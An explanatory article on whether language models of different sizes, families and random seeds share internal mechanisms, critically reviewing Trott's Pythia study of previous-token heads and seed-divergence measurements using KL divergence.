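# Convergence of internal mechanisms across language models of different size, architecture and random seed

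## What it means for two models to share a mechanism

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, which are adjusted step by step during training rather than written by a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from these weights what computations a model performs. They mostly study one trained model at a time, and a finding about one model doesn't establish whether others perform the same computations.

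Convergence is the idea that different language models share internal mechanisms, and that the resemblance increases as models grow. One version, often traced to a 2025 study of small open models, holds that large language models come to resemble one another internally even when their architectures differ, while small models that differ only in their random seed (the random number that sets a model's initial weights) stay distinct. Both "architecture" and "distinct" have more than one meaning here, and the evidence for the claim depends heavily on which meaning is used.

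### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are Transformers. A Transformer first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. A final step converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

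An attention layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the tokens before it, and copies information from them in proportion to the weights. A previous-token head, for example, puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way of writing this computation that makes single heads easier to study. According to the commentary *Transformer Circuits*, each head computes its result independently and adds it to the residual stream, the running vector that all layers share.

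A model's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of that layer's activations, which are the outputs of its individual neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes, such as whether a word is a surname. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) identifies features with directions in a layer's activations, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. Single neurons are often a poor guide to features because many respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

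A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The induction circuit is a standard example. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again some lines later. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds information to the vector for "Curie" indicating that the token before it was "Marie". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Marie" uses this information to attend to "Curie" and raises the probability of "Curie" as the next token.

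### What changes with the seed, the size and the family

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance as one trained system with a particular architecture, initial weights and training dataset. Two instances can differ in any of these.

A new seed usually changes both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. It does so in *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extends Pythia, a suite of openly released Transformers, to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so changing the seed changes how the same documents are cut and joined. The design, corpus and training settings stay fixed across seeds.

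A change of size keeps the design and the corpus the same but alters the number of layers, the number of heads or the width of the vectors. Two representations may then have different numbers of coordinates, which rules out comparing them coordinate by coordinate. The initial weights must also differ, because the weight matrices have different shapes. The four Pythia models in Trott's study are Transformers of one design that differ in size, although he calls them different "architectures".

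Models from different architecture families differ even more. Mamba, a state-space model, has no attention heads. It mixes information between tokens through a short convolution over neighbouring tokens and a running state that each new token updates. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a Mamba model with a Pythia model of similar size, trained on the same corpus with the same tokenizer. The Mamba model has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, and almost no counterpart to MLP neurons. Wang and colleagues also note that any comparison between the families includes seed differences, because a Mamba model cannot start from the same weights as a Pythia model or follow the same path through training. A measured difference between two families is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two seeds of a single family differ.

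Models in use often differ in several of these respects at once, and even models of the same family can use different circuits. GPT-2 and Pythia are both Transformers, but when earlier studies examined how they work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, they found one circuit across the Pythia sizes and a different one in the small and medium versions of GPT-2. Sun and Toneva (2026) use these studies as a test case in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*.

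### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the general idea in the third of three claims they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Interpretability researchers call this the universality hypothesis. The original evidence came from four image-recognition networks with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. All four had neurons that detect curves and neurons that detect boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned areas.

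The same essay calls this evidence anecdotal and describes a better demonstration. A researcher would first have to characterize several features and show that the same features form in many models. Correlation is not enough, since a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector respond to many of the same pictures. The researcher would then have to find matching features across several layers and show that the same weight structure connects them in each model. Most of the evidence on language models falls well short of this standard.

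Much of the research programme depends on whether different models share mechanisms. If universality holds in its strongest form, Olah and colleagues suggest, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and recognize its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Circuit analysis of large models is very resource-intensive, and Sun and Toneva point out that if a small model provably shares its interpretation with a large one, analysing the small model would be enough for both. But according to *Position* (2026), a paper that urges the study of training dynamics, researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a model trained from another seed.

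Two models can share a mechanism only in part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes weak universality as convergence in the algorithms or recurring patterns that models implement, even where their internal representations differ. Under strong universality, fine-grained findings and the methods built on them could also transfer more readily between models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, consider it unresolved which version holds, because researchers have not yet systematically measured how strong the similarities are. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models of program code, criticizes the literature for mostly treating universality as a single yes/no question, and finds that separate parts of the question have different answers.

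### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M track which adjectives belong to which noun, and then retrains the model from another seed. There is essentially no reason to expect the heads that do this in the new model to have the same numbers.

The reason lies in how a layer combines its heads. With four heads, an attention layer turns the residual stream *x* into

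*x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + *h*₃(*x*) + *h*₄(*x*)

and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Anyone can swap heads 1 and 3, along with all their weights, and the model will give exactly the same output for every input. Four heads have 24 possible orders. Pythia-14M has six such layers, so there are 24⁶, or about 191 million, ways to number the heads of the very same function. Layer numbers are different. The layers run in sequence, and a head in layer 4 works on what layer 3 has produced.

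Bali and colleagues therefore ignore the heads' index numbers and match heads by what they do. They run the same prompts through two models trained from different seeds, compare the attention weights of one head with those of every head in the same layer of the other model, and keep the closest match. But when they searched all layers, the scores rose slightly, simply because there were more candidates. Larger models usually have more heads, so a best-match score could rise with size even if the models' mechanisms had not converged.

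Features pose a similar problem. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which examines a two-layer Transformer and Pythia-70M, concludes that two seeds can learn the same features along different directions, which line up only after the whole space is rotated. The two models would therefore look unrelated in a comparison of raw coordinates but match in one that allows rotation.

Trott instead suggests comparing model components by five kinds of correspondence, an approach inspired by neurophysiology. No two brains match cell for cell, but neuroscientists can still generalize across brains by sorting cells according to their function, their connections or the genes they express.

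- Functional: the components do the same job. If removing certain heads from each of two models leaves both unable to link adjectives to their nouns, those heads correspond functionally, wherever they are.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training. Several specialized circuits, induction circuits among them, begin to form after a model has processed roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens.
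- Positional: they occupy a similar place in the stack, in absolute or relative terms. Layer 3 of a six-layer model and layer 6 of a twelve-layer model are both halfway up, so they match in relative position only.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and a second model may contain the same pairing.
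- Configurational: they share a geometric arrangement, for example if heads with the same function always fall in the same region of the space of possible weights. Trott knows of no study that has examined this for induction heads.

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other four as further evidence about how similar they are. Two models can match in one respect and differ in another. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked how different seeds of Pythia-14M learned to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. The ability developed along much the same course in every seed, but the layer containing the key attention heads varied markedly.

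Even judging whether two models correspond functionally requires deciding what counts as the same job. Sun and Toneva built models to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of the models sort the list and then inspect the result, while others count and look for duplicates. All of them exceed 96 per cent accuracy, so they give nearly the same answers despite running different algorithms. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and establishing one requires examining the models' internals.

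### Three comparisons

The claim that large models converge across architectures, while small models trained from different seeds stay distinct, combines comparisons across size, architecture and seed. Each comparison needs a measure of distance, and the result may depend on the measure. For a given measure, let the seed spread be the average distance between two models of the same family and size trained from different seeds, and let the family gap be the average distance between two models of similar size from different families.

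- Comparison A: do models of different families get closer as both grow? Here the family gap has to shrink with size.
- Comparison B: do seeds of one family get closer as the models grow? Here the seed spread has to shrink with size.
- Comparison C: do seeds of a small model lie further apart than large models of different families do? Here the seed spread at the small size has to exceed the family gap at the large size.

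Comparison C is the strictest. Suppose the seed spread falls from 2 in the small models to 1 in the large ones, and the family gap falls from 10 to 5. The answer to A and B is then yes, but the answer to C is no, because the large models' family gap of 5 is still greater than the small models' seed spread of 2.

The inference mostly works in the other direction, so a yes to C usually implies a yes to A and B for the two sizes compared. A change of family includes the differences that a change of seed makes, so the family gap at any size should be at least as large as the seed spread. If the seed spread at the smaller size exceeds the family gap at the larger size, then the family gap at the smaller size does too, and the seed spread is smaller at the larger size. This relies on an expectation about typical distances, which a particular measure could violate.

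The comparisons also need different sets of models. A requires at least two families at several sizes, B requires several seeds at each of several sizes, and C requires both families and seeds. The Pythia suite contains many seeds but only one family, so by itself it is sufficient only for B. Comparing Pythia-160M with Pythia-410M is not sufficient for any of the three, since they share a family and differ in size. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, is most directly relevant to A.

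### Two senses of "distinct"

The phrase "small seeds stay distinct" can mean that the seeds differ from one another (a large seed spread), or that they are similar to one another but differ as a group from other models.

Seeds of a small model can be distinct as a group or distinct from each other, and four points on a line can show the difference. Suppose two points are seeds of one small model and the other two are large models from different families. If the seeds are at 0 and 1 and the large models are at 20 and 22, the seeds are close together and far from the large models, so they are distinct as a group but hardly distinct from each other. If the seeds are instead at 0 and 10 and the large models are at 4 and 6, the seeds are far apart and each is closer to a large model than to the other seed, so they are distinct from each other but no longer form a separate group.

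The answer to comparison C is yes only in the second arrangement, where the distance is 10 between the small seeds and 2 between the large models. In the first arrangement, the small seeds are closer to each other than the large models are. It could still be mistaken for a case where large models converge while small ones stay distinct, because the large models are near each other and the small ones are far from them. In Trott's Pythia study, the seeds of the smallest model formed a tight, distant cluster like this, which makes them distinct as a group and is evidence against their being unlike one another.

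## The Pythia study of previous-token heads

The convergence claim comes from a Pythia study by Trott, who followed one simple mechanism through the training of 36 small models. He wanted to know whether a finding about one trained model carries over to another, and he began with a case where it should. Looking back one token helps a model predict text and is easy to learn, so even a very small model should contain a previous-token head (he calls it a 1-back head). The models were also closely matched, differing only in seed and size. Whether larger models resemble one another more was one of several questions he asked, and his evidence on it is a single regression and an appendix.

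### Measuring attention to the previous token

Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes, 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. He left out the nine seeds that van der Wal and colleagues had also released at 31 million. He examined each model at 16 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Eleven fall between step 0 and step 512, in the first 0.4 per cent of training. The other five include steps 1,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000, the final step. The fifth is unclear because the paper lists step 1,000 twice. Each step covers about 2 million tokens.

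The input came from the Natural Stories Corpus, a set of ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For every head *h* and every sentence of *n* tokens, Trott computed

*R*ₕ = [*A*ₕ(2, 1) + *A*ₕ(3, 2) + … + *A*ₕ(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1)

where *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1) is the attention weight that the head gives, at token *i*, to the token just before it. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. If the three weights in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.6. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so this head directs 60 per cent of its attention to previous tokens on average. A head that spread its attention evenly would still score about 0.14 on a 20-token sentence.

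Trott averaged each head's scores over the sentences and kept the highest value in the model. This gives one curve of 16 points per model, showing how strongly its best previous-token head attends to the previous token over training.

The score measures only where a head attends, an assessment Trott calls "purely behavioral" in his plain-language account. A head may attend to the previous token without passing on anything that later layers use. To establish what the head does, a researcher would have to disable it and see what the model can no longer do, which Trott leaves to future work.

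### When the heads appear, and where

In all four sizes the curves begin to climb at around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Trott fitted a single smooth curve to all the models together, using only the logarithm of the training step, and it accounts for 95 per cent of the variance. A model's score can therefore be predicted quite well from how long it has trained, without knowing its size or seed. The choice of text matters little, since the curves for the 14M seeds were extremely similar when Trott plotted them separately for each of the ten stories.

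The timing is measured less precisely than the *R*² suggests, because Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. Heads that form 300 steps apart in two models can therefore appear to form at the same time.

The position of the heads is much less regular. In the 14M models, the strongest previous-token heads are in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, there is some sign that previous-token attention peaks in the middle layers, and heads in later layers attend less to the previous token on average. When Trott divided a head's previous-token attention by each token's attention to itself, the results changed for where the heads appear but not for when. He concludes that the heads emerge at systematic times but not in systematic positions.

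Seeds that develop a mechanism at similar times can also reorganize it considerably later. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed ten seeds of Pythia-410M as they learned to match a verb to its subject, as in "the key to the cabinet is". By step 2,000 all ten had learned it, with a median accuracy of 96.9 per cent. Yao and colleagues then altered the heads' activations and measured the effect on the verb, and found that which heads carried the subject's number to the verb often changed later in training. If previous-token attention moved from one head to another in this way, Trott's maximum might hardly change. Seeds that reach one milestone together can also diverge in other ways. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the seeds' answers to multiple-choice questions agree less at step 10,000 than at step 1,000.

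### Differences between the sizes

Trott reduced each curve to three numbers. The onset is the earliest step at which the score's increase per unit of log step exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.01 to 0.3. The slope is that of a straight line fitted to the curve, and the peak is the curve's highest point. Larger models have an earlier onset, a steeper slope and a higher peak, and all three trends are statistically significant. The peak rises by 0.07 for each unit of log model size. If the logarithm is base 10, as in his later regression, the expected peak is about 0.1 higher for the 410M model than for the 14M model, or a tenth of a head's total attention.

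Part of the difference may come from the number of heads. Pythia-14M has 24 and Pythia-410M has 384, and a maximum over more heads tends to be higher. If every head in both models independently had a 1 per cent chance of reaching some high score, the chance that at least one head reached it would be 21 per cent in the small model and 98 per cent in the large one. Real heads are not independent, but the bias runs in the same direction, as it did in Bali and colleagues' best-match scores. Trott reports no correction. A simple one would be to compare the maxima of the 14M models with those of random sets of 24 heads from the 410M models.

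### Correlations between training curves

The convergence result starts from pairs of models. Trott computed the Pearson correlation between the curves of every two models, which for 36 models gives 630 pairs: 144 of the same size and 486 of different sizes. The mean correlation is 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes. He then fitted a regression, which can be written as

*r*ᵢⱼ = constant + 0.05 · *same* + 0.03 · log₁₀ *N*ᵢ + 0.03 · log₁₀ *N*ⱼ

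where *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between models *i* and *j*, *same* is 1 if they have the same size and 0 otherwise, and *N* is a model's number of parameters. The two positive coefficients on size are the finding. They put the expected correlation of a 160M model with a 410M model about 0.05 above that of a 14M model with a 70M model. Trott describes this as possibly consistent with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

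A correlation of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that two curves match closely, because rising curves correlate easily. Pearson's measure ignores the level and scale of a curve, so a score that climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 can correlate perfectly with one that climbs from 0.1 to 0.9. The higher peaks of the larger models therefore don't lower the correlations. Timing differences can also have little effect. For example, two curves might both stay at 0.1 for the first 11 checkpoints, after which one goes through 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and the other through 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. At the twelfth checkpoint the first curve has completed 43 per cent of its rise and the second only 13 per cent, but their correlation is still 0.98.

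Other measurements on the Pythia suite give similar correlations. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and named entities, from the models' representations throughout training. The classifiers' scores over training correlated at 0.99 on average between model sizes, and two related measures correlated at 0.98 and 0.94. The 0.95 correlation for previous-token heads is therefore ordinary for Pythia. A more informative baseline would be the correlation between one model's previous-token curve and another model's curve for an unrelated ability learned at about the same time.

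The regression's standard errors of 0.002 are also probably too small. An ordinary regression treats all 630 correlations as separate observations, but each model appears in 35 pairs, so one unusual seed shifts 35 correlations at once. In addition, model size takes only four values. These problems alone don't make the trend wrong.

Another problem is that the equation assumes size has the same effect on pairs within a size as on pairs between sizes. According to Trott's appendix, seeds of the larger models are more spread out, which suggests that correlations within a size tend to fall as models grow. If so, the positive coefficients must come from the pairs of different sizes, and they are not evidence that two seeds of the same size become more alike. The printed standard deviations, 0.04 for pairs within a size and 0.003 for pairs between sizes, don't resolve this, because the second is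 hard to reconcile with a regression that predicts differences of about 0.05 among pairs between sizes. The two figures may be swapped.

### The separation ratio

In the appendix, Trott maps the correlations using multidimensional scaling, which places items in a plane so that similar ones lie close together. The main axis of the map follows model size, and the nine 14M seeds form a tight group at some distance from the rest. For each size, he calculates a separation ratio by dividing the mean distance from the centre of its group to the centres of the other groups by the mean distance of its own seeds from their centre. The ratio is 11.4 for 14M, 3.37 for 70M, 2.42 for 160M and 4.0 for 410M.

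A lower ratio is easy to mistake for convergence between sizes, but it can come about in several ways. The following distances are invented.

| Situation | Distance to other groups | Distance of seeds from own centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Seeds spread out, group stays put | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Group moves closer, seeds stay as tight | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Group moves away and seeds spread out more | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |

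The ratio falls from 10 to 2.5 in each of the last three rows, but a group moves closer to the others in only one of them. In the last row, the group's distance from the others doubles. Trott attributes the decline to groups being both wider and closer together in the larger models, but he doesn't give separate figures to show how much each change contributes.

His appendix ends with the remark that "larger models of different architectures are relatively more similar to each other". By "architectures" he means sizes of Pythia, so the remark has no bearing on convergence across architecture families. The ratio of 11.4 reflects how tightly the 14M seeds cluster, so it doesn't show that small seeds differ from one another. If the groups do widen as models grow, seeds of the same size become less alike on this measure.

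The 410M models interrupt the decline, since their ratio is higher than those of the 70M and 160M models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the nine 410M seeds, 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. If these two seeds also have unusual attention curves, they increase the spread within the 410M group. Leaving them out would then raise the group's ratio above 4.0, making the decline across model sizes even less steady.

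### The gap in size as a possible confound

The 14M models may be isolated on the map partly because their size is, on average, the furthest from the other three. On a log scale, where one unit is a factor of ten, 14M lies 0.70 from 70M, 1.06 from 160M and 1.47 from 410M, a mean of 1.07. The table gives the same calculation for the other sizes. The calculation uses only the models' nominal sizes and does not appear in Trott's paper.

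| Size | Separation ratio | Mean log₁₀ distance to the other three sizes | Seed spread implied if map distance followed log size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 11.4 | 1.07 | 0.09 |
| 70M | 3.37 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 160M | 2.42 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 410M | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

The smallest and largest models have the highest ratios, and the two middle sizes have the lowest. This is roughly the pattern to expect if training curves changed steadily with log size and nothing converged. That would also explain the awkward value for 410M.

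The gap can't explain everything, because the mean log distance of 1.07 is only slightly more than 0.88, while the ratio of 11.4 is almost three times 4.0. The last column divides the mean log distance by the ratio, which gives the spread each group would have if distances on the map were proportional to distances in log size. On that crude assumption, the 14M seeds are the tightest group and the 160M seeds are almost three times as spread out. The ratios can therefore be reproduced without any convergence between sizes, provided that the small seeds resemble one another more than the large ones do.

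The same confound affects the regression, which includes the size of each model but not the difference in size between them. The mean difference is 1.07 for the three pairs of sizes that include 14M and 0.51 for the other three. Pairs of larger models correlate more strongly, but they are also closer in size.

Trott's existing data could separate the two explanations. The log distance between 14M and 70M (0.70) is nearly the same as that between 70M and 410M (0.77). If only distance matters, the two sets of pairs should have similar correlations. If larger models do grow more alike, correlations should be clearly higher for the 70M–410M pairs. Adding the 31M seeds would provide another test. The mean log distance of 14M from the other sizes would drop to 0.89 and that of 410M would rise to 0.94, so 410M would become the most isolated size. Until someone runs such a test, the confound is only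 a possible explanation of the size effect.

### Trott's replies to objections

Trott anticipates that readers will find the case study too narrow. He replies that he deliberately chose a simple mechanism and closely related models, because if researchers hope to generalize at all, they should be able to do so here. He therefore treats the case as a lower bound on how tractable the problem is. This is a fair defence of his framework for comparing models, but it limits what the study can contribute to the convergence claim, since agreement on a simple mechanism among closely related models is weak evidence about harder mechanisms or more distant models.

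Another objection is that few models come with several seeds and saved checkpoints. Trott concedes this and adds that existing models are also not a representative sample of possible models, because they reflect particular commercial and research interests. He replies that a question can matter even if it is hard to study, and he suggests starting with Pythia and OLMo 2, another openly released suite.

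Trott also responds to two reasons for not worrying about generalization. The first is that interpretability researchers may only want to describe individual models, so their findings needn't apply to others. He thinks their search for universal circuits shows that they want more than this. The second is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in each new model from scratch. He argues that researchers would still need terms for describing how all these models differ, and that being able to state what makes two models alike is itself a sign of progress.

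### A second test of the 14M seeds

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott tested the nine 14M seeds on a more demanding task. They used sentences in which the word before an ambiguous noun settles its meaning, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the noun and checked how well these distances predicted people's judgments of how related the two meanings are. They also recorded how strongly each head attends from the noun to that word. They did this at all 154 checkpoints, compared with 16 in the earlier study.

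Final performance varied between the seeds, but the sharp changes in performance again came at about the same checkpoints in every seed. The largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the strongest attention to the deciding word was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

The two tests overlap, so this is not fully independent confirmation. The deciding word always comes directly before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head will attend to it. In the main 14M model, two heads in layer 3 stood out. When Rivière and Trott inserted extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one head kept attending to "friendly", while the other mostly attended to "of", as a previous-token head would. Some of the agreement in timing may therefore come from heads that Trott had already measured.

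The second study adds a causal test. Rivière and Trott disabled the two heads by setting to zero the weights that determine which tokens they attend to. This reduced the main 14M model's performance on the task by about a fifth compared with disabling other heads in the same layer. In Pythia-410M, disabling six selected heads had a far smaller effect, perhaps because other heads do overlapping work. They did not repeat the test on the nine seeds, so the idea that the layer 3 heads of some seeds do the same job as the layer 4 heads of others is still an inference from their attention patterns.

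The small models therefore do differ in position from seed to seed. Neither study reports whether position varies less across seeds in the larger models, as convergence with size would require. The cause of the variation is also unknown, because each seed changes both the initial weights and the training batches. Van der Wal and colleagues released six more runs at 160M, three that vary only the initial weights and three that vary only the training batches, which researchers could use to look for the cause at that size.

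## Whether seeds agree in their predictions

Predictions provide the most direct support for the claim that small models trained from different seeds stay unlike one another. Two such models of the same size share a vocabulary, so a researcher can give both the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to every possible next token, without first matching their heads or layers.

### Measuring agreement between seeds

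Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compare seeds by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two next-token distributions *p* and *q*, this is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · log [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)]

summed over all tokens *s* in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose there are only three tokens, and one seed gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

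0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085

and the unit is the nat. Swapping the two seeds gives 0.092, because KL divergence is not symmetric.

Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as the negative of the expected divergence between two seeds, averaged over contexts. It rises towards zero as the seeds become more alike, and is −0.085 in the example. They estimated it for five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M, on 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus.

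### Four phases of training

Agreement does not rise steadily. Fehlauer and colleagues distinguish four phases, with approximate boundaries.

| Phase | Steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0–16 | Hardly changes | Nearly the same probability for every token |
| Sharp convergence | 16–256 | Falls steeply | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context |
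| Sharp divergence | 256–2,000 | Rises steeply | Context begins to matter |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models, mostly level in the smallest | Context matters |

In the last phase, seeds of larger models reconverge faster, while seeds of the smallest models end training about as far apart as they began. On this measure, the spread between seeds at the end of training shrinks as models get larger, so the answer to comparison B is yes. Trott's attention curves from the same suite suggest the opposite, since his 14M seeds formed the tightest group. Both results can be right, because his curves track one easily learned mechanism, while a model's predictions depend on everything it has learned.

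At step 0, every model predicts a nearly uniform distribution, with some noise from its initial weights, so predictions from different seeds are not very far apart. By the end of training, small models trained from different seeds differ by a similar amount, but now because they have learned somewhat different things about which token comes next.

The last phase starts as the models get better at using distant context, an ability researchers associate with induction heads. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilize training, but the only evidence is this timing. Previous-token heads appear at around step 1,000, while the seeds' predictions are still moving apart, so acquiring the same component does not immediately make two models' predictions more alike.

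### Which words the seeds agree on

Agreement between seeds varies widely from word to word. Seeds agree fairly well on frequent tokens and keep most of that agreement through the sharp-divergence phase. On infrequent tokens, they end up further apart than at initialization. Seeds also end up agreeing more on function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words are usually frequent, so Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that includes both properties, and it supported the main results.

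Even the 410M models have only partly reconverged. Their final agreement on singular, plural and proper nouns is no better than at step 0, and for some of these it is worse. Among sample tokens, the divergence is about 0.01 for "ptions", a word ending that the preceding letters largely determine, about 0.41 for "founded", and 2.87 for the capitalized fragment "LEY".

Two checks suggest that the phases also occur with other text and other models. Fehlauer and colleagues used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, to compare how the seeds divide their probability between the two, and found broadly the same pattern. They also tested MultiBERT, a set of Transformers that fill in masked words and differ only in their seeds. These models also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but no checkpoints exist between steps 0 and 20,000, so the first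 two phases cannot be observed. MultiBERT also comes in only one size, so it cannot be used to confirm the effect of size.

Fehlauer and colleagues note that their text sample is small and mostly English, and that the gradual increase in the learning rate early in training may affect the first phases. They also note that models with different tokenizers assign probabilities to different sets of tokens, so most model families can't be compared directly using KL divergence.

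### How seeds can grow apart while each improves

During the sharp-divergence phase, every model's loss keeps falling, so the seeds' predictions get closer to the true distribution of the text while diverging from one another.

For example, suppose that in some context the true probabilities of three tokens are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Two seeds that have not yet learned to use context both predict one third for each token. Their divergence from each other is 0, and the truth diverges from each by 0.46 nats. Later, one predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Both have learned that the first token is likely, so the truth now diverges from each by only 0.12 nats. But they make different mistakes about the other two tokens, so their divergence from each other has risen to 0.22 nats.

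Two models that matched the true distribution of text perfectly would make identical predictions, so disagreement between models must eventually shrink as they approach that distribution. A model's average loss is the unavoidable uncertainty of the text plus a remainder ε, the KL divergence of the true distribution from the model's. If two models have the same ε, Pinsker's inequality implies that the total variation distance between their predictions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is on average at most √(2ε). This limit is 0.2 when ε is 0.02. It reaches 1, the largest possible distance, when ε is 0.5, so at that point the inequality no longer restricts how much the models can disagree.

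Fitting the same data better therefore makes models' predictions converge, but only once the fit is good. The argument doesn't depend on architecture, so it applies equally to a Transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text.

### Why correlation and KL divergence can disagree

Van der Wal and colleagues describe the same Pythia runs as largely stable, meaning that measures such as accuracy have a small standard deviation across seeds. Seeds of the same size reach similar accuracy but can still get different questions right, so the researchers also compared individual answers. They used Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, agreement with seed 0 peaks at about 0.7 near step 1,000, drops to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stays there. They suspect the early peak arises because the untrained models all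 choose the same wrong answer.

Over the same later period, each seed's answers move steadily closer to its answers at the end of training. The seeds are therefore settling, but on partly different answers. The slow reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found doesn't appear in κ, which is calculated only from the option each model ranks highest, not from the probabilities it assigns.

Correlation can miss differences too. Suppose one model again predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and a second model squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). The second model ranks the tokens in the same order but is more confident. The two models' surprisals (negative log probabilities) lie exactly on a straight line, so their correlation is 1, but their KL divergence is 0.19 nats, more than twice that of the first example. Correlation can also miss similarity.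 Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two untrained models have surprisals with a correlation near zero, however close both are to uniform. A study that measures correlation will therefore find that small models trained from different seeds become much more alike over training, while a study that measures KL divergence will find that they return to the divergence they started with.

### Outlier runs

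The two 410M runs with loss spikes, seeds 3 and 4, are the only Pythia runs whose final accuracy on any of four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for these outliers in the weights. They computed statistics for each checkpoint, such as the overall size of the weights, and used them to fit a hidden Markov model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. In normal runs the states occur in a fixed order. The two outliers entered one state early, never reached the next and later returned to an earlier one. These differences appeared long before their accuracy was affected. States fitted to the 31M, 70M or 160M models also separate the two outliers from the other 410M seeds, but states fitted to the 14M models do not. The method gives little early warning, because it needs at least 120,000 of the 143,000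 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which appear to include one of these outliers. If so, four of the ten pairs at 410M involve a faulty run. If this affects the result, it probably makes the 410M seeds look less alike than normal runs would.

### Seeds of larger models

Pythia's multi-seed runs stop at 410M parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity* (Smith, Reddy and Schwab, 2026), an abstract for a meeting of the American Physical Society, describes a model about four times larger, with 1.7 billion parameters. It was trained along with variants that differ only in initial weights, data order or the subset of data used. The variants have different output distributions but become more similar over training, which fits the slow-reconvergence phase. The abstract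 gives no numbers for this similarity, and a single model size cannot show whether seeds agree better in larger models.

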